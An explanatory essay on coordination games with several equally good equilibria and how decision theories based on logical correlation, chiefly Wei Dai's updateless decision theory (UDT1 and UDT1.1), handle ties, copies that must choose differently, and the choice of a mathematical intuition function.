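# Coordination games with several equally good outcomes, and why they trouble decision theories based on logical correlation

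## Logical correlation and games with several equilibria

In a coordination game, players do well by choosing actions that fit together, and at least two combinations fit. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. The payoffs don't favour either side, yet each driver has to pick one. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of determining which of several equilibria the players should play and which they will play.

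The same games cause problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. In several decision theories, some from 2009 or later, an agent reasons that others who think as it does will reach matching decisions. This reasoning works well when one joint outcome is better than all the others. When two or more are equally good, or when the players rank them differently, an agent can accept the reasoning and still not know what to do.

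### Reading a game

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. For two players, a table called a payoff matrix shows all of this. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) gives the following example, which one can read as two people choosing separately where to eat.

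| | Sushi | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| **Sushi** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pizza** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

One player picks a row while the other picks a column. In the resulting cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write σᵢ for player i's strategy, σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The combination is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

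uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Both players choosing pizza passes this test, since a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Both choosing sushi passes too, since a player who switches alone loses 1. So the game has two equilibria in pure strategies, where each player simply picks an action.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each player picks at random with set probabilities and independently of the other. If each picks sushi with probability 2/3, then sushi and pizza each have an expected value of 2/3 for the other player, so neither gains by changing strategy. The players fail to meet four times in nine, and each expects less than in either pure equilibrium.

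One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here pizza for both Pareto-dominates sushi for both. If we replace the 2s in the table with 1s, the two pure equilibria are equally good, and neither Pareto-dominates the other. This tied version matters most below.

Players who can all see some random signal, such as a public coin toss, can agree on "heads sushi, tails pizza" and always meet. Such a plan is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each player receives a signal, the signals may be correlated, and no player gains by changing only how they respond. In the tied game, both players get the full payoff of 1 if they use a shared coin, compared with an average of 1/2 if each tosses a private fair coin. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, stresses that a correlated equilibrium still belongs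 with Nash's approach. The signals are correlated, but each player chooses how to respond to them while treating the others' plans as fixed.

### Playing against a copy

Decision theories based on logical correlation give up that last assumption. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

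If the other player's choice is held fixed, defecting always gives a higher payoff. A player who defects gets 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, and 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Suppose the two players are exact copies of one deterministic program, in separate rooms, with identical inputs. Both outputs come from the same computation, so either both copies cooperate or both defect. The cells with payoffs 3 and 0 would require the program to return different outputs for the same input, which cannot happen. Of the two remaining outcomes, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each copy and mutual defection is worth 1, so the agent does best to cooperate.

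Neither copy affects the other. No message passes between the rooms, and unplugging one copy would not change the other's output. The two decisions are linked only because the same reasoning produces both, which is what "logical correlation" means here. The term also covers decisions produced by similar reasoning, though the argument is clearest when the reasoning is identical.

The story also works without copying machines. Fourny describes a thought experiment by the psychologist Richard Shiffrin and colleagues in which one person makes the row player's choice, takes a drug that erases short-term memory, and then makes the column player's choice. She knows that both choices are hers but cannot make them together. It would be odd for her to defect on the ground that the other choice is already fixed.

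The Nash view and the logical correlation view disagree about what the other players would have done if one player had chosen differently. On the Nash view, they would still have chosen as they did, while on the logical correlation view, they would have made the same different choice. The Nash view looks right for two drivers who have never met. It looks wrong for two runs of one program, because if only one run had come out differently, the program would have given two different answers to the same problem.

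### Hofstadter's rule

Douglas Hofstadter drew this conclusion for people as well as programs in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, a *Scientific American* column of June 1983 that appears in his 1985 collection (Hofstadter 1985). He calls people who reason this way superrational. His argument starts from a claim about reasoning: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." If all rational players must make the same choice, each need only ask which choice is best when everybody makes it.

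To some readers this sounded like magic, as if one person's decision could affect another's. Hofstadter replied that he believed in the universality of reasoning, not in any mystical kind of causality. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. Fourny recalls that when Hofstadter put a twenty-player prisoner's dilemma to his colleagues, Martin Gardner, the magazine's long-time mathematics columnist, saw that it resembled a well-known puzzle about predicted choices but still defected, with some regret.

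Hofstadter stated his rule for variants of the prisoner's dilemma. Fourny extends it to every symmetric game, meaning a game in which all players have the same strategies and swapping the players around leaves the payoffs unchanged. A combination of strategies is a *Hofstadter equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- it lies on the diagonal of the matrix, so that every player uses the same strategy v;
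- no other point on the diagonal pays more: uᵢ(v, v, …, v) ≥ uᵢ(w, w, …, w) for every player i and every strategy w.

In the prisoner's dilemma this picks out mutual cooperation, and in the original sushi and pizza game it picks out pizza. It does not always pick out a Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The pure Nash equilibria are the two outcomes where exactly one driver swerves. Both are off the diagonal, so superrational drivers reach neither and both swerve instead.

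Fourny also proves that a Hofstadter equilibrium never gives a player less than that player could guarantee alone by picking the strategy with the best worst case. This holds because the best diagonal payoff is at least as high as any other diagonal payoff, and each diagonal payoff is at least as high as the worst payoff in its row. Superrational players may still pass up a gain from cheating.

### Four theories that use the dependence

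In causal decision theory, as in Nash's analysis, an agent values an action by what it physically brings about. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compare the theory with two rivals by the probability each assigns to a state of the world s when evaluating an action a. Causal decision theory uses P(s | do(a)), the probability of s after an intervention that sets the action and leaves everything causally upstream unchanged. The agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy in the other room, so a causal agent defects.

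Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability P(s | a). Cooperating is excellent evidence that one's copy cooperates, so an evidential agent cooperates. Functional decision theory, which Soares and Levinstein defend, keeps the idea of an intervention but applies it to the algorithm that produces the act instead of the act itself. The agent considers what would follow if that algorithm returned a, in which case every other instance of it would also return a. A functional agent therefore cooperates too.

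Evidential and functional decision theory agree about copies but disagree about correlations that have some other origin. Soares and Levinstein use a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. The letter arrives. Paying is now strong evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. A functional agent refuses, because the output of her algorithm affects whether she gets such letters but not whether she has termites. Soares and Levinstein take this as decisive against the evidential theory, which still has defenders. The dispute doesn't matter for the copies' dilemma, because the correlation there comes from the decision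 itself.

Functional decision theory grew out of two earlier proposals. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarizes his theory in one sentence: choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. The other proposal is updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai (2009) describes in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Its distinguishing feature is that the agent scores its possible responses by its prior, without first updating its beliefs on what it has observed.

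Dai's example is Counterfactual Mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and dismissed the tails case sees only a loss of $100 from paying. An updateless agent still counts both cases and pays, because if the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

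### UDT1

Dai's first version, now called UDT1, treats the agent as a program with source code S. It receives an input X, a string that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, and so will any program that calls a different subroutine S′ on X, provided S′ always gives the same output as S on the same input. Dai calls the first kind of effect computational consequences and the wider class that includes both kinds logical consequences. Since no real agent could trace all of them with certainty, he assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities, and acknowledges that building one is an unsolved problem.

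McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out. Let E be a complete course of events, that is, one execution history for each program the agent cares about, and let U(E) be its utility. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability of E, supposing that the agent returns Y on input X. The expected utility of an output is then

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

and UDT1 returns the output for which this sum is largest. (In a later revision, UDT1.1, the agent first picks a whole mapping from inputs to outputs.) For two copies in the prisoner's dilemma with the same input, M gives probability 1 to mutual cooperation on the supposition that the output is "cooperate", and probability 1 to mutual defection on the supposition that it is "defect". If U is one copy's payoff, the sums are 2 and 1, and the agent cooperates.

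Much depends on M. Soares and Levinstein similarly admit that, for functional decision theory, nobody has a full account of what would be true if a given function returned a different output, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as correlated. This gap matters little for exact copies with identical inputs, because any acceptable account must make their outputs match, but the difficulty with ties arises even in that case.

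### When several outcomes are best

When two UDT1 copies with the same input play the tied version of the restaurant game, in which meeting over sushi and meeting over pizza are both worth 1, EU_X(sushi) and EU_X(pizza) both equal 1. McAllister's definition has the algorithm return "that output" which attains the maximum, but here two outputs attain it. Hofstadter's rule also allows a tie, because its second condition uses ≥, which makes both-sushi and both-pizza Hofstadter equilibria. Strictly, then, each rule returns a set of best options and determines an action only when that set has one member.

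Fourny notes that several equilibria may emerge when there are ties on the diagonal, which contradicts the premise of superrational reasoning. He is unsure what Hofstadter would make of such games. This worry is serious because Hofstadter's argument requires reasoning to lead to a single answer. If reasoning shows only that sushi and pizza are tied for best, all rational players will independently reach that conclusion, and they can still end up in different restaurants.

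Fourny sets the problem aside by assuming that no player is indifferent between two outcomes, and suggests adding a little noise to the payoffs of games that break this assumption. This is reasonable for his purposes, but it doesn't explain how the players match. If both add the same noise, they match because it acts as a tie-breaking rule they happen to share. If each adds their own, one may favour sushi and the other pizza, just as if they had tossed private coins. The worst-case guarantee doesn't help either, since every option tied for best on the diagonal satisfies it.

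Any actual program will return something. Suppose it runs through the options in alphabetical order, keeping the best so far. It ends with pizza if it replaces its current candidate only when the next option is strictly better, and with sushi if it also does so when the next option is equally good. Both programs maximise expected utility as UDT1 requires, and two copies of either will meet, but one program paired with the other will not.

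There are three separate questions here: which outcome will occur, which one the agent should aim for, and what would make that aim non-arbitrary. The first is a factual question about the players, and for two copies of a known program one can answer it by reading the code. The second is about advice, and a set of tied outcomes does not answer it. On the third, alphabetical order settles what the copies do, and an agent that knows its copy follows this rule has an excellent reason to follow it too. But that reason depends on the rule already being in place, so it doesn't justify having adopted alphabetical order rather than its reverse, under which the copies would have met just as reliably over sushi.

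## Two copies that must choose differently

Copies with identical inputs always make the same choice, so in the tied restaurant game two copies of one program meet no matter how the program breaks ties. In 2010 Wei Dai described a game that two copies win only if they choose differently. Copies following his own theory, UDT1, appeared to lose this game, so he revised the theory.

### Dai's game

Omega, a very reliable predictor who sets many of the puzzles in this literature, tells you that there are now two copies of you. The copies are numbered 1 and 2, and you are number 1. Each of you must pick A or B without communicating. If your picks differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything.

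| | Copy 2: A | Copy 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1: A** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| **Copy 1: B** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, and one in which they do the reverse. Dai assumes the copies have the same preferences and that these preferences don't favor "me". Each copy therefore values the other's money as much as its own, so success is worth 20 to each and failure 0.

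Hofstadter's rule doesn't help here because it compares only outcomes in which both players use the same strategy, and they get nothing when both take A or both take B. If the players can randomise, the best common strategy is for each to toss a private fair coin. When each picks A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2, so each copy averages $5 at best. Two people who could talk beforehand would do twice as well by agreeing that number 1 takes A and number 2 takes B.

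The numbers make such a plan possible because a deterministic program can return A on one input and B on the other. Without them, it would return the same letter both times. A public coin toss wouldn't help, because both copies would see the same side and respond in the same way.

Dai had expected UDT1 to find this solution. He repeats his explanation of what went wrong in a comment on *UDT1.01*, the first of ten posts about turning updateless decision theory into a workable algorithm. In working through examples, he had often described UDT1 as finding the best complete strategy and then acting on it, but its definition mentions only the best output for the input at hand. He had assumed that choosing outputs one at a time would still produce the best strategy, because UDT1 accounts for the logical correlations between its instances, but the numbered copies looked like a counterexample.

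### UDT1 on input 1

S(1) is the program's output on input 1, and S(2) is its output on input 2. When UDT1 receives a 1, it compares what would follow from S(1) = A with what would follow from S(1) = B. The payoff also depends on S(2), so the mathematical intuition function M must specify how S(2) varies with S(1). This was easy when both copies had the same input, but here the inputs differ, and a program can return the same output for both or a different output for each.

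Dai first supposes that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. The two letters play the same role in the game, so by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. UDT1 therefore calculates that either output leads to $0, although winning strategies exist.

Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Either output then gives each copy $10, so UDT1 is indifferent and can return A. But the other copy follows the same steps on input 2, finds the same tie, and also returns A. Both copies get $0, and the supposed implication is false.

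Weaker correlations don't help either. Let q be the probability, according to M, that S(2) matches S(1). Symmetry between the letters requires the same q whether S(1) is A or B, so

EU₁(A) = 20(1 − q) = EU₁(B).

Dai's two cases are q = 1 and q = 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as a coin toss has q = 1/2 and expects 10 from either letter. Both letters have the same expected payoff for every value of q. If both copies then break the tie alphabetically, they both choose A and do worse than they would on average if each tossed its own coin.

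Each copy can understand its link to the other in two ways. "My copy reasons as I do" is true, but it gives no reason to prefer A to B, because the other copy can use any argument for A that doesn't mention the number, and if both act on it they fail. "My copy does what I do" implies that either letter will fail, so it gives no reason to prefer A either. Nobody had to separate these readings in the prisoner's dilemma, because copies who reasoned alike also acted alike, which was what they wanted.

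Predicting the other copy doesn't obviously help the agent. If copy 1 predicts that copy 2 will return A because it comes first alphabetically, copy 1 should return B. But copy 2 can make the same prediction about copy 1 and also return B. If each copy predicts that the other will return B, both switch back to A.

The argument depends on M. Under McAllister's definition, whoever specifies the algorithm chooses M, and he argued that a UDT1 agent with a suitable M wins the game.

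### Choosing a whole mapping

Dai's remedy was to have the agent choose a mapping from inputs to outputs instead of a single output. When UDT1.1 receives an input, it first works out the logical consequences of every mapping it could implement, without using the input, and picks the best one. It then looks up the output which that mapping gives for the input it received.

McAllister writes this as a small change to the formula for UDT1. Let f be a mapping, and let M(f, E) be the probability of the course of events E, supposing that the algorithm implements f. The expected utility of the mapping is

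EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

If f\* is the mapping for which this sum is largest, the algorithm returns f\*(X) on input X.

With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are four mappings to compare:

| Mapping | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0 |
| AB | A | B | 20 |
| BA | B | A | 20 |
| BB | B | B | 0 |

Each mapping specifies both S(1) and S(2), so M can calculate its utility directly from the rules of the game. The agent no longer needs to know what S(1) implies about S(2).

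The mappings AB and BA, each named for its outputs on inputs 1 and 2, tie for best. Dai has the agent pick AB, so copy 1 returns A. Copy 2 makes the same calculation, also picks AB, and returns B, and each copy gets $10. A lexicographic tie-breaking rule, which picks whichever of the best mappings comes first in dictionary order, produces this result.

Using dictionary order doesn't save UDT1 in the symmetric analysis, because it applies the order to letters and both copies return the same one. UDT1.1 applies the order to mappings from inputs to letters, so copies that follow the same mapping can still return different letters. As McAllister notes, the calculation of f\* doesn't depend on any input. At that stage the agents are like exact copies with identical inputs, the case where logical correlation is most secure.

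The shared tie-breaking rule is essential because copies that pick different winning mappings always fail. If copy 1 picked AB and copy 2 picked BA, both would return A. If they picked the mappings the other way round, both would return B. If each used a private fair coin to choose between AB and BA, they would pick the same mapping half the time and average $5 each, the same as if they ignored their numbers and tossed a coin for A or B. Comparing whole mappings narrows four candidates to two, but the copies need a common way of choosing between those two to do better than a coin toss.

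One reader objected that an agent who has already seen the 1 can choose only what happens on input 1, since it doesn't control the other half of the mapping. But UDT1.1 behaves as though it had stored the 1 without reading it, chosen a mapping, and then read the 1 to find out which part of the mapping applied. The agent doesn't have to force itself to keep an earlier commitment, because its program already works this way.

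The same reader offered a case in which setting the number aside seems harder to justify. Suppose copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ. Once each copy learns its number, it has a reason to outwit the other, and the reader would then choose at random to avoid being predictable. The exchange ended in agreement that "input" has to mean information the agent hasn't yet processed. Anything it has already processed counts as part of its program and may have altered its probabilities or utilities. In Dai's story you hear your number after learning of the copying but before hearing the rules, so one could quibble about whether the number is still unprocessed. But it doesn't change what either copy wants, so an agent loses nothing by setting it aside.

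Dai's game is a very small case of a general problem. *UDT1.01* considers a predictor that knows what an agent would do in each of four situations, with two actions available in each. The predictor can assign any payoff to each of the 16 combinations of actions, so the best action in one situation may depend on what the agent would do in the other three. The problem does not require literal copies, because the agent's possible selves in the four situations are related in the same way as copies 1 and 2.

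Finding the best mapping can take an enormous amount of computation. With m possible outputs and k possible inputs, there are mᵏ mappings. *UDT1.01* treats each possible history of observations as a separate input for an agent that acts repeatedly. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, there are 31 histories and about two billion mappings over five steps. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 histories and roughly 10³⁰⁸ mappings. A general shortcut is unlikely, according to the post, because for any mapping one can devise an environment that rewards only that mapping and punishes all others. UDT1.1 therefore needs further assumptions about the environment to be a practical algorithm.

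### Is a deterministic tie-break enough?

Several readers thought Dai had made an easy problem sound hard. One solved it and explained how. Another argued that ordinary expected utility maximisation handles the game, provided that the agent breaks ties as the solver had. This reader added that an agent that didn't break ties this way would want to start doing so if it expected games of this kind, and that only agents inclined to randomise would have trouble. One critic thought this sounded like a theory that told agents to "decide to use the best decision theory".

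Determinism alone is not enough. UDT1 with a symmetric M and alphabetical tie-breaking is deterministic, and both copies return A. The habit must use the copies' numbers, as in "number 1 takes the first option and number 2 takes the second", which is already a mapping from inputs to outputs. The suggestion is right about what wins the game, but it assumes both the step that UDT1.1 adds, choosing such a mapping, and a shared rule for breaking the remaining tie.

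Dai replied that these readers had missed the point. He agreed that the problem wasn't hard and had given a solution himself, but he wanted to know whether an agent could reach the right decision by considering logical correlation alone. The rule "number 1 takes A" solves only this game. Dai also complained that people respond to decision problems by explaining how they would decide, when the task is to design an algorithm that would solve the posted problem and every other problem it might face.

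A sceptic asked why anyone should want to solve the problem by logical correlation alone, when the aim is just to make the right decisions. Dai's reason was that he hoped to explain how agents with different programs and different preferences could reach an outcome that was good and fair for all of them, with each pursuing its own preferences and taking logical correlations into account. His fix is straightforward only when all the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. Agents with different programs can't all run the same search over joint mappings and rely on getting the same answer.

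If correlation is too weak to coordinate two copies who want the same thing, it is unlikely to coordinate strangers who want different things. Dai concluded that this larger problem might be unsolvable in that form, and that one might have to work from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge preferences and getting agents to join the arrangement. He later posed a harder version of the game in which the two agents prefer different equilibria.

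The game doesn't fully support this pessimism. It shows that a symmetric dependence between the two outputs gives no reason to choose either letter. It doesn't rule out a better theory of logical dependence that uses the difference between 1 and 2.

### Mutual prediction without a joint plan

Vladimir Nesov hoped for something of that kind. He thought that Dai's game was essentially the prisoner's dilemma between copies, without the shared label. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have an option called "cooperate", and the shared name makes it easy to treat their two acts as a single choice. Nesov asked what would change if Omega told the numbered copies to give the same answer instead of different ones, and he thought this difference shouldn't matter.

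If we swap the names of copy 2's options, so that its A is called B and its B is called A, the copies win by returning the same letter, even though the inputs, payoffs and underlying choices are unchanged. UDT1 with a symmetric M and alphabetical tie-breaking returns A for both copies in either version, so it loses with the original names and wins with the new ones. Its success therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

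Nesov wanted the players to coordinate by reasoning about each other. Player 1 thinks about player 2, who is thinking about player 1, so player 1's reasoning includes player 2's view of player 1's decision. The players don't need to be alike, which would make the method more general than one that relies on common source code. Dai answered that he didn't see how this could work at all, and asked how mutual prediction would solve his game or any other problem that might show its advantage.

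In a later exchange Nesov conceded part of this. He accepted that there is a simple solution from the point of view of the agent before it sees its number, because the strategy it chooses then governs both later copies. He also found it far from clear how a copy that had seen a 1 could control a copy that had seen a 2. But he still expected there to be a solution from the copies' own positions, because the same problem can be set for two agents who have nothing in common, and so never shared an earlier point of view, and one would expect them to solve it too. He wrote that specific examples would have to wait for a much better understanding of how agents explore the consequences of their decisions.

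His argument gives a reason to look for a method but doesn't supply one. Any such method would have to stop each copy from alternating between A and B as it responds to its prediction of the other, and make the two copies settle on different letters.

### What UDT1.1 fixes

Years later, two writers on decision theory disagreed about which defect Dai had repaired. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a post by a writer who uses the name cousin_it, prompted the disagreement. It proposed that players who all have the same utility function follow the simplest of the best equilibria. This would solve Dai's game, cousin_it said, given some kind of tie-breaking. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, asked whether "some kind of tie-breaking" wasn't basically UDT1.1.

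In cousin_it's view, tie-breaking can't be what distinguishes UDT1.1, because every decision theory relies on it as a technical assumption, including standard expected utility theory. To separate the two issues, cousin_it proposed a variant of Dai's game in which both agents prefer one of the winning outcomes to the other. No outcomes tie for best in this variant, so UDT1.1 picks the better mapping. According to cousin_it, UDT1 still can't solve the game, because there is no obvious way to prove what utility follows from the first agent's output alone.

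Demski regarded UDT1.1 as a method of equilibrium selection. Dai had introduced it under the title "explicit optimization of global strategy". When players share a utility function, an optimal global strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, so choosing that strategy can count as choosing among equilibria. cousin_it answered with two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

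- *The matching game.* If both press button 1, both win $100. If both press button 2, both win $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing.
- *The obedience game.* The experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100. Otherwise they get nothing.

The matching game has two pure equilibria, so the players must select one, but cousin_it held that UDT1 can solve it. Alice and Bob have the same input, and the reasoning that works for exact copies leads them both to button 2. The obedience game has only one equilibrium, because obeying raises the payoff from $100 to $500 if the other player obeys and from nothing to $100 if the other player doesn't. Yet cousin_it held that only UDT1.1 can solve this game. On this view, UDT1.1 corrects how UDT1 handles observations,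 and equilibrium selection is a separate problem.

Demski couldn't see why UDT1 would fail to obey, unless it believed that its obedience was correlated with disobedience by its copy. Demski was thinking of Dai's version of UDT1, in which M supplies probabilities, while cousin_it preferred a version that acts only on what it can prove. When cousin_it's version receives an observation X, it looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive X take this action, I'll get this utility".

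Suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1. She wants to prove that if everyone with that instruction obeys, the utility is 500. She can't easily do this, because Bob may have heard "press button 2", and the statement doesn't specify what he would then do. UDT1.1 instead looks for proofs about whole mappings from instructions to buttons. The mapping "press whichever button the experimenter names" covers both players and provably yields $500 whatever the instructions are.

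Demski's doubt is justified when probabilities replace proofs. Let a be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice obeys, and let b be the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Alice expects 100 + 400a from obeying and 100b from disobeying. Since b is at most 1, disobeying is never better. The two are equally good only when a = 0 and b = 1, which means Bob is certain to do the opposite of what Alice does. UDT1 therefore obeys under almost any M.

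Probabilities also change the result in the variant of Dai's game. Suppose AB is worth 24 and BA is worth 20, and again let q be the probability that the copies match. Copy 1 expects 24(1 − q) from A and 20(1 − q) from B. Copy 2 expects 24(1 − q) from B and 20(1 − q) from A. Unless q = 1, copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and UDT1 wins. If q = 1, each copy is certain that the other will match it, and still expects zero from either option.

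cousin_it allowed for this, saying that the difference between the theories might become fuzzier with mathematical intuition in place of proofs. Perhaps UDT1 would then solve problems that it couldn't solve before, and the only way to find out was to formalise mathematical intuition.

Demski doubted that UDT1 is dependable even in the matching game. It chooses button 2 because it assumes that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated, but nothing in Dai's theory reliably leads an agent to believe in such correlations. Suppose Alice thinks Bob's choice is independent of hers and that he will press button 2 with probability p. She expects 200p from button 2 and 100(1 − p) from button 1, so she presses button 1 whenever p is below 1/3. If Bob reasons the same way, both press button 1 and get $100 each, and neither can gain by switching alone.

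*UDT1.01* treats this as the general weakness of UDT1, which it describes as acting as if its choice were independent of everyone else's. This description is harsher than Dai's, since M can include correlations, but it fits an agent whose M includes none. UDT1.1 avoids the $100 outcome because it compares the combined results of both players' moves.

So cousin_it's description fits the obedience game in its proof-based form, and Demski's fits the matching game when the players can't count on being correlated. In Dai's original game, comparing mappings also leaves AB and BA tied, a difficulty that the variant removes. As cousin_it says, every decision theory needs some way to break ties. But a single agent can break a tie by any method, including a private coin, and lose nothing, whereas two copies who each use a private coin to choose between AB and BA lose half their expected winnings.

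## Should the agent be certain or uncertain about the outcome?

Dai's case against UDT1 assumes that the function M treats the letters A and B alike. He proposed changing the algorithm. In June 2010, four months after he posed the game, Tyrrell McAllister and Vladimir Nesov discussed whether UDT1 could win with a better M. McAllister proposed functions that make each copy certain of what the other will do. Nesov thought nothing in the game justified such certainty.

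### Is the game really symmetric?

In the comments on McAllister's post *UDT agents as deontologists*, Nesov told Dai that he was wrong to assume symmetry and drop probabilities. Dai had argued that if S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, then S(1) = B must imply S(2) = A. Nesov objected that S is a fixed program, so S(1) has only one value. If that value is A, then "S(1) = B" is a false statement of mathematics, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies anything. The two implications therefore need not be symmetric. An agent usually can't prove which supposition is false before it decides, so it has to work with probabilities, and Nesov saw no reason for these to be symmetric either.

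Dai answered that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he couldn't find anything in UDT1 that did. Nesov pointed to the inputs, since 1 and 2 are different numbers. He thought the asymmetry was hidden inside M, which Dai's description of UDT1 leaves unspecified. The probabilities in M depend on what an agent can work out with limited resources, and that depends on the details of the implementation.

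This was a claim about what M might contain, without an example. McAllister agreed that UDT1 could handle the game, and supplied one.

### Sixteen candidates for M

One world program runs UDT1 twice, once on input 1 and once on input 2. It has four possible execution histories:

| History | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | 0 |
| F | A | B | 20 |
| G | B | A | 20 |
| H | B | B | 0 |

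With two inputs, two outputs and four histories, M(input, output, history) has 16 entries. Half of them must be zero. For example, M(1, A, G) = 0, because copy 1 returns B in history G. (McAllister's first version broke this rule by a slip, with M(2, A, H) = 1 where he needed M(2, A, E) = 1. He later corrected it.)

The remaining eight entries form four pairs, one for each supposition about what a copy returns, and each pair must add up to 1. The formalism requires little else. McAllister notes in his write-up that the definition of UDT1 doesn't even specify how far M can inspect the world program's source code.

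If every entry must be 0 or 1, each pair allows two possibilities, and there are 2⁴ = 16 candidate functions. One can sort them by what each copy expects of the other. A copy has four possible patterns of expectation:

| What a copy expects the other to return | Value of A | Value of B | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whatever it does itself | 0 | 20 | B |
| B, whatever it does itself | 20 | 0 | A |
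| The same letter as itself | 0 | 0 | A, by tie-break |
| The opposite letter | 20 | 20 | A, by tie-break |

Each copy can have any of the four patterns, which again gives 16 combinations. Dai considered two of them, one in which both copies expect the same letter and one in which both expect the opposite letter. With alphabetical tie-breaking, a copy returns B only if it has the first pattern, so the copies win in the six combinations where exactly one of them has it and lose in the other ten.

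McAllister's example was one of the six. Copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 therefore values A at 20 and B at 0 and returns A, while copy 2 values B at 20 and A at 0 and returns B. History F occurs, as both copies expected.

### Three conditions

Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had chosen the winning strategies and then labelled them mathematical intuition (M). Adjusting M can make an agent take any available action, so the same method would "prove" that some agent performs well in any situation, and also that some agent makes the worst possible choice.

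McAllister first replied that he was giving an existence proof. Dai hadn't said where M comes from either, and someone could build a UDT1 agent with this M that would win the game, so the game alone didn't force a move to UDT1.1. He then tried to meet the objection by finding conditions on M that don't mention which functions win. There are three:

- *Binary.* M assigns each history a probability of 0 or 1, so the agent is certain what would follow from each output.
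- *Accuracy.* The utility that the agent expects from the output it actually returns is the utility it gets.
- *Counterfactual accuracy.* Suppose someone interferes with the program so that it returns a different output on one input, and leaves its outputs on all other inputs alone. M must give probability 1 to the history that would result.

The first condition leaves the 16 candidates above. The other two eliminate every function in which a copy expects the other to return the same letter it does. If copy 1 has this pattern, it returns A by tie-break and expects to win nothing. If copy 2 returns B, they win 20, so copy 1's expectation was wrong. If copy 2 returns A, the expectation was right, but copy 1 also believed that returning B would have led to H. Changing copy 1's output alone would have left copy 2 at A and produced G instead.

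Expecting the opposite letter fails in a similar way. Copy 1 again returns A, this time expecting 20. If copy 2 also returns A, they get nothing and copy 1's expectation was wrong. If copy 2 returns B, copy 1 gets the 20 it expected, but it was wrong to think that returning B would have led to G, because copy 2 would still have returned B.

Each copy must therefore expect a fixed letter from the other, which leaves four functions. If both expect A, both return B and get 0 instead of the 20 they expected. If both expect B, both return A, with the same result. Only two functions pass all three conditions:

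| Supposition | Certain history, first function | Certain history, second function |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 returns A | F | E |
| Copy 1 returns B | H | G |
| Copy 2 returns A | E | G |
| Copy 2 returns B | F | H |

The first is McAllister's original example, which leads to F. Under the second, copy 1 returns B and copy 2 returns A, which leads to G. Both win, and McAllister reached the same pair by filling in the entries one at a time and following every branch.

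The conditions test the agent's beliefs, and they rule out four of the six winning functions along with all ten losing ones. In one of the rejected winning functions, copy 1 expects to match copy 2 and so expects to get nothing, while copy 2 correctly expects copy 1 to return A and returns B. The copies get 20, but McAllister rejects the function because copy 1 didn't expect that payoff. This supports his claim that he wasn't just selecting winning functions.

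But counterfactual accuracy is a stronger assumption than it looks. When an agent asks what would happen if it returned something else on input 1, the condition requires it to hold the output on input 2 fixed. Combined with accuracy, this means that each copy's output must be a best reply to the other's actual output, so the two outputs form a Nash equilibrium. The two surviving functions correspond to the game's two pure equilibria, and both win because each equilibrium gives the best possible outcome.

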